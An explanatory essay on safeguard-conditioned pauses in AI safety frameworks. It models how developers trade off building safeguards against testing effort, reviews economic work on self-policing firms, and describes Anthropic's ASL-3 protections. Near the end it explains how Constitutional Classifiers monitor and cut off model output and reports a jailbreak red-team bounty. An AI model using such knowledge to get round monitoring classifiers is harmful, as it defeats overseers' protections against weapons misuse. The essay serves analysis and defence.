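# How safeguard-conditioned pauses affect AI developers' testing and safety investment

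## What a safeguard-conditioned pause asks of an AI developer

A safeguard-conditioned pause halts the training or release of an AI model when its developer finds a dangerous ability before the required safeguards are ready. The pause lasts until those safeguards are ready. Safeguards are measures against misuse or theft of the model, or harmful behaviour by the model itself. The pause is a type of if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a stated ability, the developer will have stated protections in place or accept delay.

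AI companies make these promises in frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on testing for severe risks and responding to them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, covers twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine include conditions for halting release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

Under the rule, a developer that finds nothing dangerous in testing can carry on, while one that finds a danger may have to stop as its competitors continue. Supporters think this risk will push companies to build safeguards ahead of time. Critics think it will push companies, which usually run the tests themselves, to look less hard for dangers.

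### The rule in one example

The usual example is a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make one, and few of those would want to. A language model that could replace an expert adviser would make that expertise available to any determined person with access to the model. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the early version of the idea, went through this case step by step in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

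The developer first sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. Karnofsky's threshold is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He assumes the person has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has a similar threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic measures that help against what the same people could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

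The developer then runs dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model and another group only search engines and textbooks, then see which group produced a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use stand-ins. The cheapest are question sets in biology and chemistry: if the model does worse than a person working without AI, the developer can argue that it would make a poor adviser. In a more expensive kind of test, volunteers carry out the hard laboratory steps on a harmless substitute. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting.

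A model that reaches the threshold needs the matching safeguards. Anthropic grouped these into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards with higher numbers for more capable models, and took the idea from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. In the short account in Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, ASL-1 is for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 is for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful to an attacker. CBRN-3 calls for ASL-3, which has two parts:

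- The deployment standard deals with users. It combines several layers of defence, such as training the model to refuse, automated detection of misuse and quick repair of any weakness. Testers who play the part of attackers must then show that real ones would be highly unlikely to get consistent help.
- The security standard deals with theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. The standard covers terrorists, criminal groups and corporate spies, but leaves out state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected it to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

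The halt applies if either part is missing. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic had to stop training after a positive test while it analysed the result (Anthropic, 2023). If the analysis confirmed that the model was close to the next level of risk, training stayed stopped until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. If the test proved too cautious, the company would write a new one, update the policy and resume training.

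Under the 2025 version, Anthropic could try interim measures before halting, such as blocking answers in one subject or moving the weights to an isolated network, provided they gave the same level of assurance as ASL-3. If it could not do this, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the gap was in security, delete the weights. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater capability.

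What a company must do to end a pause depends on which safeguard was missing. It can resume release once it meets the deployment standard, but it can continue training if it meets only the security standard. It also has to check that the model does not already need the next level of safeguards.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools, further training or more attempts. It is needed because a model does not show everything it can do when someone types in a question. A model that guides testers through the hardest steps of a protocol has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt or stopped too early.

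A test that tries ten methods of eliciting a model's abilities measures the highest ability the model shows under any of them. The danger depends on the highest ability it would show under any method an attacker might find, including methods nobody has invented yet. The measured figure can equal the true one but cannot exceed it, and trying an eleventh method can only raise the measured figure or leave it unchanged. OpenAI's framework, in the passage that METR reproduces, treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic conceded in 2023 that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models".

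Safety training makes a model's dangerous capabilities harder to measure. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test however much it knows, so under several frameworks, developers test a version that rarely refuses.

Showing that a model has a dangerous capability is also difficult, but for different reasons. The model may have memorised the answers to a published test. Tests that are practical to run are easier than the real task, so a high score on a biology quiz shows that the model knows biology, but not whether a novice could use that knowledge. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that it was high.

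One of the two remedies developers have tried is a buffer. In 2023 Anthropic aimed to set its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous, and to test after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly missed the trigger could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be at only about two-thirds of the dangerous level. This calculation holds only if elicitation is good enough to put the trigger in the right place, and Anthropic dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support it.

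The other remedy shifts the burden of proof, so that the developer does not have to prove a model is dangerous before acting. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold, or else treat it as having crossed. Precautionary activation means switching on the safeguards without deciding whether the model has reached the threshold. It does less about weak tests, because the developer can still cite a model's failure on one as evidence of safety, and much then depends on who judges that evidence.

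### Who decides

The developer mostly makes the decisions itself. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, were mainly responsible for them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appears in the table below, is an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

| Step | Who decided under Anthropic's 2025 policy |
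|---|---|
| Writing or changing a threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed; the board approved, in consultation with the Trust |
| Ordering a full assessment | Fixed triggers applied; the Responsible Scaling Officer could also order one |
| Running the tests | Anthropic's own researchers, who added outside evaluators' findings where available |
| Reading the result | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
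| Judging the safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Approving interim measures | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then told the board and the Trust |
| Settling unclear wording | The Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive |

Anthropic also promised that about once a year it would commission an outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the conclusions were right.

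The other large developers have similar arrangements. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body decides whether the case for releasing a model is adequate. xAI leaves less to judgement in one respect, because it will release a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry benchmark. But xAI developed the benchmark, with help from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and chose the cut-off.

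Karnofsky saw this as a weakness of a young system. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, he wrote that long-term success would probably depend on qualified outside auditors and regulation.

### Where the rule came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 in talks with AI companies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked a developer to state which abilities it could not yet handle safely, what protections it relied on, how it would test, what it would do if a model went past the limit, and how outsiders could check. METR hoped this would suit both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop where danger appeared and otherwise continue. Anthropic drafted its own policy with METR's advice and published it on 19 September, a week before METR's post.

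OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with frameworks of their own. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. In the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, each company agreed to publish a framework and set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from governments "as appropriate". The companies also promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

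In a paper published that September, Karnofsky presented if-then commitments as a general form that companies could adopt and regulators could enforce. He warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing after large commercial opportunities.

Some of this has since become law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement, and the European Union's Code of Practice commits its signatories to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Developers must describe their thresholds under SB 53, but they choose the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes a threshold for help with known biological weapons and a promise to maintain ASL-3 protections.

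### The escape clause

A pause by one careful developer may achieve little if a careless one carries on. METR raised this problem in its 2023 proposal and suggested an escape clause that would let a developer relax its commitments if competitors did not match them. To use the clause, a developer would have to believe that the risk from others' continued work was unacceptably high, and to have exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. METR argued that a policy with such a clause would still require rigorous testing and give a developer reason to work on its protections, if only to avoid that announcement.

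Anthropic's first version was narrower. It allowed for "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state's reckless AI development made global catastrophe imminent and AI would help in the defence. The company would act only in consultation with governments.

By 2025 the condition was easier to meet. A footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. The company would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation, but the exception no longer required an emergency or a hostile state. Such a clause can also make a company take the threat of a pause less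 seriously, because managers who expect a rival to reach the threshold first with weaker safeguards have less reason to expect that they will ever have to stop.

### Four ways to avoid a halt

A developer pauses only when four conditions all hold: its safeguards are not ready, its tests have found the ability, it judges that the result reaches the threshold, and the rule still applies. A developer that wants to keep training and releasing models can avoid a pause by changing any one of these conditions.

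An AI developer can prepare early, so that the safeguards are ready when a model requires them. The pause is meant to encourage this. Anthropic described it as a direct incentive to solve safety problems "as a means of unlocking further scaling". Its first policy also promised to manage the company's finances so that it could afford to pause.

A developer can reduce its search effort, which is how thoroughly it looks for dangerous abilities, including the number, difficulty, timing and elicitation of its tests. Because a test gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, less effort tends to produce lower scores, and an outsider who sees a low score cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the abilities or the tests failed to find them.

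A developer can interpret test results leniently, by treating a borderline score as a pass or deciding that the test was too cautious. Sometimes the lenient interpretation will be correct, which is why the 2023 policy provided for it.

A developer can also change the rule by raising the threshold, weakening the required safeguard or removing the promise to stop. All twelve frameworks that METR compared include provisions for revising them.

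## A simple model of how much a developer prepares and how hard it tests

A developer can avoid a halt by preparing early or by testing weakly, and it decides how much of each to do. A small cost model can show when a pause rule should push it towards one or the other. The model here is an original illustration, not a result from the literature, and its dollar figures are invented. In it, the developer obeys the rule and minimises its own expected costs. Before the developer knows whether its next AI model has the dangerous ability, it chooses how much to spend on safeguards (s) and how much search effort to put into testing (e).

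### The developer's costs

The developer picks s and e to make this total as small as possible:

s + k(e) + p[d(e)·c·T(s) + (1 − d(e))·M]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| s | Spending on safeguards before the results are in | $0 or $400 million |
| k(e) | Cost of the tests | $0 if cursory, $10 million if thorough |
| p | Chance that the model has the dangerous ability | 0.5 |
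| d(e) | Chance that the tests find the ability if it is there | 0.2 if cursory, 0.9 if thorough |
| c | Cost of each week of pause | $100 million |
| T(s) | Weeks until the safeguards are ready | 30 if unprepared, 4 if prepared |
| M | Private cost of a miss | $1,000 million |

The developer pays for safeguards and testing whether or not the model has the ability. The part in square brackets applies only if the model has it. If the tests find the ability, the developer pauses for T weeks at a cost of c per week, and if they miss it, the developer releases the model and bears M.

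The private cost of a miss, M, is what the developer expects to lose through lawsuits, departing customers and new regulation. It is usually much less than the harm to society. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could do more damage than its developer is worth, and a company cannot lose more than it has. If M equalled the full social harm, the developer would have the right incentives without any rule.

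*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) provides a formula for the detection chance, d(e). It ranks tests by the level of danger they can pick up and gives each level a sensitivity, the rate at which the tests catch it. The chance of missing that a model has crossed a threshold then falls exponentially with the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. In one illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. A developer whose tests have modest but equal sensitivity at every level has just under a 10 percent chance of never noticing the crossing. If the tests are less sensitive above level 6, the chance rises to 40 percent. Tests that stop near the threshold are therefore much weaker than they look, because they cannot catch a model that has gone well past it.

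Because the formula is exponential, search effort also has diminishing returns. Under this formula, a 90 percent chance of detection requires about ten times as much sensitivity as a 20 percent chance.

### When preparing and testing pay

An extra dollar spent on safeguards saves money only if it shortens a pause that actually happens. A pause happens with probability p·d(e), when the model has the ability and the tests find it. The developer should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar:

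p·d(e)·c·[−T′(s)] = 1

Here −T′(s) is how many weeks the next dollar spent on safeguards cuts from the wait. If the developer does not expect to test, d(e) and the left-hand side are both close to zero, so no spending on safeguards is worthwhile.

Extra search effort costs k′(e) and raises the detection chance by d′(e). Each additional find replaces a miss, which costs M, with a pause, which costs c·T(s). The developer should keep adding effort until the cost of a little more equals the gain:

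k′(e) = p·d′(e)·[M − c·T(s)]

If the pause would cost the developer more than the miss (c·T(s) > M), the right-hand side is negative and the developer does best by testing as little as it can get away with, even if tests are free.

Preparation and testing each make the other more valuable. Preparation shortens the pause, so finding the ability costs the developer less. Testing makes a pause more likely, so shortening the pause is worth more. The cross-derivative of total cost is p·d′(e)·c·T′(s), which is negative because spending on preparation shortens the pause. Total cost can then have two low points, one where the developer prepares and tests and one where it does neither. The same rule can therefore lead two similar companies to respond in opposite ways, or one company to respond differently in different years.

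### A worked example

With the values in the table, the developer has four options. Their expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Thorough tests | Cursory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 640 | 840 |
| Unprepared | 1,410 | 700 |

A prepared developer with thorough tests spends 410 at the outset. If the model has the ability, the developer faces a 90 percent chance of a four-week pause costing 400 and a 10 percent chance of a miss costing 1,000, for an expected cost of 460. The model has the ability half the time, so this adds 230 and brings the expected total to 640. An unprepared developer with cursory tests spends nothing at the outset. If the model has the ability, the developer faces a 20 percent chance of a 30-week pause costing 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of a miss costing 1,000, for an expected cost of 1,400. Half of that gives an expected total of 700.

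Preparing and testing thoroughly has the lowest expected cost, as supporters of the rule would hope, but a developer that now does neither could easily fail to switch to doing both. Suppose its safety team asks only for the $400 million safeguards budget. If the developer keeps its tests cursory, approving that budget raises its expected costs from $700 million to $840 million. If the team instead asks only for thorough tests, approving them raises expected costs by $710 million, of which only $10 million is for the tests themselves. Approving both requests would save the company $60 million, but managers who considered them separately would have grounds to reject each one.

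The good outcome also requires preparation to shorten the wait a great deal. Suppose the same $400 million cuts the wait only to 20 weeks, perhaps because the hard part of the safeguards is research that more money would not speed up. Preparing and testing thoroughly then costs $1,360 million, so the developer does better by doing neither, which costs $700 million. The two options cost the same when the wait is a little over five weeks. Preparation that shortens the wait only partway doesn't help much here because the developer spends the full $400 million and still faces a pause that costs more than a miss.

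The developer's decision also depends on how likely it thinks the model is to have the ability. With a four-week wait, it prepares and tests only if it puts that chance above about 44 percent. Below that, the expected savings on a pause do not cover the cost of preparing for one. Managers who are sincerely optimistic about their models will therefore behave much like managers who want to avoid bad news.

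### The effect of a costlier miss

A larger private cost of a miss makes testing worthwhile again. With the 20-week wait and M at $4,000 million, preparing and testing thoroughly costs $1,510 million. Testing thoroughly without preparing costs $1,560 million, and doing neither costs $1,900 million. The developer now tests whether or not it prepares, and preparing saves it only $50 million.

The rule accounts for little of this. Without it, releasing the model untested would carry an expected loss of half of $4,000 million, or $2,000 million. Preparing, testing and pausing voluntarily would still cost the developer $1,510 million, so it would be better off doing that.

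At the original M of $1,000 million, the comparison goes the other way. A developer under no rule could skip both safeguards and tests, at an expected cost of $500 million. Under the rule, its best option costs $640 million. The developer could therefore save $140 million by dropping the rule before it starts to prepare, even when the rule works as intended.

With the four-week wait, there are therefore three ranges for the private cost of a miss:

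- Below about $830 million, the developer neither prepares nor tests thoroughly, even with the rule.
- Between about $830 million and $1,310 million, it does both, but only because of the rule.
- Above about $1,310 million, it would do both anyway.

With the 20-week wait, the middle range almost disappears, running only from about $2,890 million to $2,910 million. These boundaries depend on invented figures, but they show that a pause rule changes a self-interested developer's behaviour most when safeguards respond quickly to spending and a miss would hurt the developer moderately.

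Once the results are in, the temptation to drop the rule also depends on whether the developer prepared. A prepared developer that finds the ability faces a pause costing $400 million, which is less than the cost of a miss, so it has reason to comply. An unprepared developer faces a pause costing $3,000 million. Suppose it can abandon the rule, release the model, and bear the $1,000 million plus $200 million in damage to its reputation. A find then costs it at most $1,200 million, and the expected cost of neither preparing nor testing falls from $700 million to $520 million. That is less than the $640 million expected cost of preparing and testing, so a developer that expects to be able to drop the rule will not prepare for it.

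### Economic theory on unwelcome information

Economists have long studied firms that can choose whether to learn something bad about their own products or conduct. Much of this work focuses on whether knowing makes the firm worse off than not knowing.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model a firm that can pay to find out how much harm its product will cause. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a firm that publishes nothing, since it may never have tested. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm can no longer hide a bad result, and customers no longer suspect a firm that publishes nothing, because they conclude that it has no results. Both changes make testing less valuable to the firm, so fewer firms test.

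Polinsky and Shavell show that society could be better off under either compulsory or voluntary disclosure. Compulsory disclosure gives customers all the information firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to gather more. The earlier work they cite includes a 1985 paper by Matthews and Postlewaite on acquiring and disclosing information when acquiring it costs nothing.

A pause rule discourages testing in a similar way, but the effect can be stronger. In the disclosure model, the duty to publish everything makes firms less willing to pay for tests, but no firm would turn down a free one, because information always helps it set a price that suits the true level of harm. Under a pause rule, an unprepared AI developer might turn down even free tests. In the worked example, moving from cursory to thorough tests would raise its expected costs by $700 million even if the tests were free.

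Less testing is not always a loss to society, though this objection has less force for AI developers. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure can lead firms to gather too much information, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. His paper concerns information about a good's value, some of which only helps the buyer or seller get a better price. Some tests of AI systems, however, look for abilities that could kill people outside the transaction.

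A second strand concerns liability for harm. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, reached a more hopeful result. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes however careful it was, it gathers the socially best amount of information and takes the right amount of care. Under negligence, where it pays only if it was careless, the outcome depends on the details of the rule. A strictly liable firm has no reason to avoid learning about a risk, because it will pay for the harm whether or not it knew, and knowing helps it prevent the harm. A pause rule differs because the developer has to pause only if it finds the ability.

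Insurance can weaken the incentives that liability creates. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) adds insurance to Shavell's setting and finds that information can have negative value to the person who might cause the harm. Someone who doesn't know their risk can insure against the whole range of possible losses at an average price, but if they investigate before buying insurance, they may learn that their risk is high and have to pay a higher price.

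Liability insurance would lower a developer's private cost of a miss, M, but probably not the cost of a pause. If insurance halved M to $500 million in the worked example, preparing and testing would cost $615 million, more than the $500 million cost of doing neither. Insurers could restore some of the incentive to prepare and test by charging higher premiums to companies with poor records.

### Firms that police themselves

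The closest parallels come from research on companies that investigate their own wrongdoing. American law holds a company responsible for many crimes that its employees commit at work, even if it tried to prevent them. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) argued that this can discourage a company from looking for such crimes. Monitoring deters some employees, but it also uncovers offences that the authorities would have missed, and the company is then penalized for them. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) concluded that to have a reason to detect and report a crime, a company must expect a lower penalty if it does so than if it does not.

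In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) developed the argument by separating prevention from policing. Prevention makes a crime harder or less rewarding, for instance through tighter security at a drug warehouse or pay that depends on long-run profits. Policing raises the chance of catching the offender, for instance by recording brokers' calls with customers. A heavy penalty on the company reliably encourages prevention, which reduces the number of offences without making the company more likely to be caught for the rest. The penalty's effect on policing is uncertain, because policing reduces offences but also exposes those that remain.

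Spending on safeguards resembles prevention and testing resembles policing, which helps to explain why making a pause more painful (raising c) can have opposite effects on the two. If a developer expects to test, a higher c gives it more reason to spend on safeguards that shorten the wait. But a higher c also gives every developer more reason to test less, so as not to find anything.

Arlen and Kraakman also describe a credibility problem. A company may promise to investigate and report any crime, but employees may doubt that it will follow through, because these steps are expensive and come after the damage is done. A promise to pause has the same weakness, because the developer makes it before facing the losses a pause would bring. Staff who expect the developer to give way will not treat the safeguards deadline as firm.

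The published model most like the one above is in *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), which studies companies that check their own compliance with pollution law. A company first decides whether to investigate and then, if it finds a problem, whether to fix it. Investigating leaves a record, which makes the regulator more likely to learn of the problem. *Environmental Self-Auditing* gives the example of the Coors Brewing Company, which found through a costly review that beer spilled at its Colorado brewery was causing illegal emissions. The state would never have known if Coors had not disclosed this, and it used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

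The incentive fails in the following invented example. A leak does $100 of harm and costs $60 to fix. The regulator has a 50 percent chance of discovering it if the company has investigated and a 10 percent chance if it has not. If the fine is $200, a company that knows about the leak faces an expected fine of $100, equal to the harm, so it does better to make the $60 repair. A company that has not investigated faces an expected fine of only $20, so it has no reason to investigate, even for free, if that would lead to a $60 repair. The leak then goes unrepaired, and society loses the $40 difference between the harm and the cost of the repair.

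Pfaff and Sanchirico find that problems too expensive to be worth fixing also deter a company from investigating, because finding them gains it nothing and raises its chance of a fine. A negligence rule removes this deterrent, since the company pays nothing for leaving such problems alone, but the company still undervalues the problems that are worth fixing.

A company that finds a leak can usually fix it and carry on, but an unprepared AI developer that finds a dangerous ability has to stop until the safeguards exist. This makes the AI case harder, because the developer loses something by finding the ability even if it does everything right. In both cases, the remedy has to reduce what the company loses by looking for problems or increase what it loses by not looking.

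### How rivals change the cost of a pause

A developer without rivals loses fairly little in a pause. It still pays for staff and computing, and its revenue is delayed. If it has rivals, it loses some of that revenue for good, because customers sign contracts elsewhere and build their products around another company's model. Researchers and investors may leave too. The weekly losses may also grow as the pause goes on. A two-week pause might cost very little, but a competitor might launch a model during a ten-week pause.

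*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple way to see the size of this effect. In its game, two developers race towards a large prize and share a market along the way. A safe developer pays for precautions, while an unsafe one skips them and moves faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

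With the standard values, two safe developers each earn 1 unit a round and split a prize of 10,000. If one turns unsafe and moves one and a half times as fast, the safe one earns only 0.6 a round and gets none of the prize. Most of the cost of being careful therefore comes from losing the race, since the precautions themselves cost little.

At that speed, the developers would be better off if both were safe whenever the chance of disaster is above about 33 percent, but competition pushes them towards unsafe development until that chance reaches about 78 percent. Han and colleagues report that when more developers join the race, there is no longer any range of risk in which developers choose safety without outside intervention. The game is highly simplified, since each developer is safe in either every round or none, and the winner takes the whole prize. AI companies that sell similar products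 to different customers lose less from any one delay.

The cost model represents rivals with a higher c. The table below keeps the other values from the first example, including the four-week wait for a prepared developer and an M of $1,000 million. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Cost of a week's pause | Cheapest choice under the rule | Expected cost | Lowest cost with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
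| 30 | Unprepared, thorough tests | 465 | 465 |
| 40 | Unprepared, cursory tests | 520 | 500 |
| 100 | Prepared, thorough tests | 640 | 500 |
| 200 | Prepared, thorough tests | 820 | 500 |
| 300 | Prepared, cursory tests | 920 | 500 |

As competition raises the weekly cost of a pause, the developer tests less, then more, then less again. At $30 million a week, even a 30-week pause costs less than a miss, so the developer tests thoroughly and accepts the delay. At $40 million, the long pause costs more than a miss but not enough to justify $400 million of preparation, so the developer stops testing. From about $50 million, it pays to prepare, and testing becomes worthwhile again. Above roughly $240 million, even a four-week pause costs nearly as much as a miss. The developer still builds the safeguards in case it finds the danger anyway, but runs only cursory tests.

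The developer's gain from abandoning the rule, by contrast, rises steadily with the cost of a pause, from $20 million when a pause costs $40 million a week to $420 million when it costs $300 million a week. If competition matters mainly through c, its clearest effect should be on whether the rule stays in place.

Rivals can affect the other terms as well. Bova and colleagues list competition as one of the barriers to good testing because it draws resources towards faster deployment, which leaves too few tests for the higher levels of danger. In the cost model, competition raises k(e), since an engineer who builds tests is not building the product. It could raise or lower the private cost of a miss. Customers can punish an unsafe company more easily when they have alternatives, but a company may expect less blame if its competitors are releasing equally dangerous models.

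A rule that applies to every developer only partly lowers c. If all developers reach the threshold together and none is ready, none loses its place in the race by pausing. But if one has prepared and another has not, the unprepared one still falls behind. This gives developers a good incentive to prepare, but it also gives an unprepared developer a reason to avoid finding the ability.

### What the model leaves out

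This simple model leaves out false alarms. Real tests sometimes flag an AI model that could not help anyone do harm, and the developer then pauses unnecessarily. If thorough tests wrongly flagged one harmless AI model in ten, they would add $20 million to a prepared developer's expected costs and $150 million to an unprepared one's. The two original low points would remain, but an unprepared developer would have even less reason to test thoroughly.

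The model also assumes that safeguards are useful only after testing has found an ability. In practice, a developer that has built safeguards may run some of them on every release, so that a missed ability does less damage. Suppose this cuts a prepared developer's cost of a miss from $1,000 million to $200 million. Its cheapest option is then to prepare and test cursorily, at $520 million, compared with $600 million for preparing and testing thoroughly, so safeguards become a substitute for testing. Precautionary activation could have this effect. The weaker testing would be less worrying than it looks, provided that the safeguards work.

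Search effort also doesn't capture the design of the tests, which developers mostly choose themselves. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) study sellers who choose how to test their own goods and conclude that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A developer could spend heavily on a pass/fail test and still learn little about how far its model is from the threshold.

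The model's largest omission is the developer's staff. It treats the developer as one decision-maker that cares only about money, but many AI researchers chose their work because they worry about these risks. If they would resign, complain publicly or refuse to work on a release they thought was poorly tested, then M, the cost of a miss, is higher than the legal and commercial losses alone. Staff are likely to have the most influence where the financial comparison is close. With a four-week wait, adding $500 million to M is enough to make the developer prepare and test without a rule, while a 20-week wait would require adding about $1,900 million.

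Managers may lean the other way. Arlen and Kraakman point out that managers of publicly held companies bear much of the burden of preventing and policing misconduct but do not directly bear the company's liability for it. Those managers may have retired or moved to another firm by the time anyone discovers the misconduct. An AI executive whose bonus depends on this year's release has a similar reason to discount the losses from a miss but not those from a pause.

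The executives' incentives then depend heavily on who controls each decision. If a safety team has the authority to test thoroughly even if the executives object, the company's expected costs in the first example are $640 million with preparation and $1,410 million without it, so the executives have a strong reason to fund the safeguards. If the executives first decide not to fund the safeguards, thorough tests add $710 million to the company's expected costs, so the executives have a strong reason to restrict the safety team.

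## Whether the threat of a pause gets safeguards built earlier

Supporters of safeguard-conditioned pauses expect developers to build safeguards before they need them, because they would have to stop without them. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) presents this mainly as a matter of planning, since a company that expects a dangerous ability in a certain number of years can work out what staff and security it will need by then. The paper quotes Anthropic's remark that its security and safety teams "have had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of reaching ASL-3 in time.

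Paul Christiano, who advised METR on the idea, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that policies like Anthropic's create urgency around protective measures and make a pause more likely if those measures come late. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's first policy, expected more from the pause itself in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He imagined models reaching a level of capability at which nobody yet knew how to show they were safe. Companies, unable to train larger models, would move resources into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, until they could show it. Hubinger also thought companies would accept such terms early on, because people give up possible future gains more readily than present ones. But by the time a pause is due, those gains are immediate, so the company has more reason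 to regret its promise.

Karnofsky did not think the promise to pause had to be unbreakable. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on its 2026 policy. In a personal essay defending that policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the original hope was that companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

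In the cost model, weak testing can spare a developer a pause, but not the embarrassment of missing a public target that has its own date. Embarrassment can therefore encourage preparation without discouraging testing, though it probably hurts a company much less than a long pause would.

The rule may also change how executives see safety work. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) described leaders who see model development as essential to the company and safety as nice to have. Under an if-then commitment, unfinished safety work could delay the next model. Painter, METR's policy director, said he had seen these policies lead companies to hire and spend on security and safety in ways he doubted they otherwise would have, though he gave no figures.

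### Anthropic's preparation for ASL-3

Anthropic's ASL-3 work is the best-documented test of the argument. The company promised the safeguards in September 2023. In January 2025 its researchers published a new defence against misuse, and a footnote described the work as part of the company's RSP commitments. Early that year Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it judged not to need ASL-3, and then decided to protect its next most advanced model anyway. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before it might have to use them, and that it expected to need practice. Anthropic activated them as a precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

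Supporters predicted this order of events, though Anthropic had little time to spare. Within a few months, it went from a model that it was confident did not need ASL-3 to one that might.

The deployment standard was hard to meet because of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In 2024 Karnofsky called getting models to refuse reliably an open problem that nobody was certain to solve by any particular date. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of limited use.

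### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's main defence is a set of separate AI models that monitor the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company trains them. Staff first write a "constitution", a list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes many example questions and answers for each subject. The researchers translate and reword these examples, disguise some with known jailbreaks, and train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a limit.

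Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of a safeguard. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

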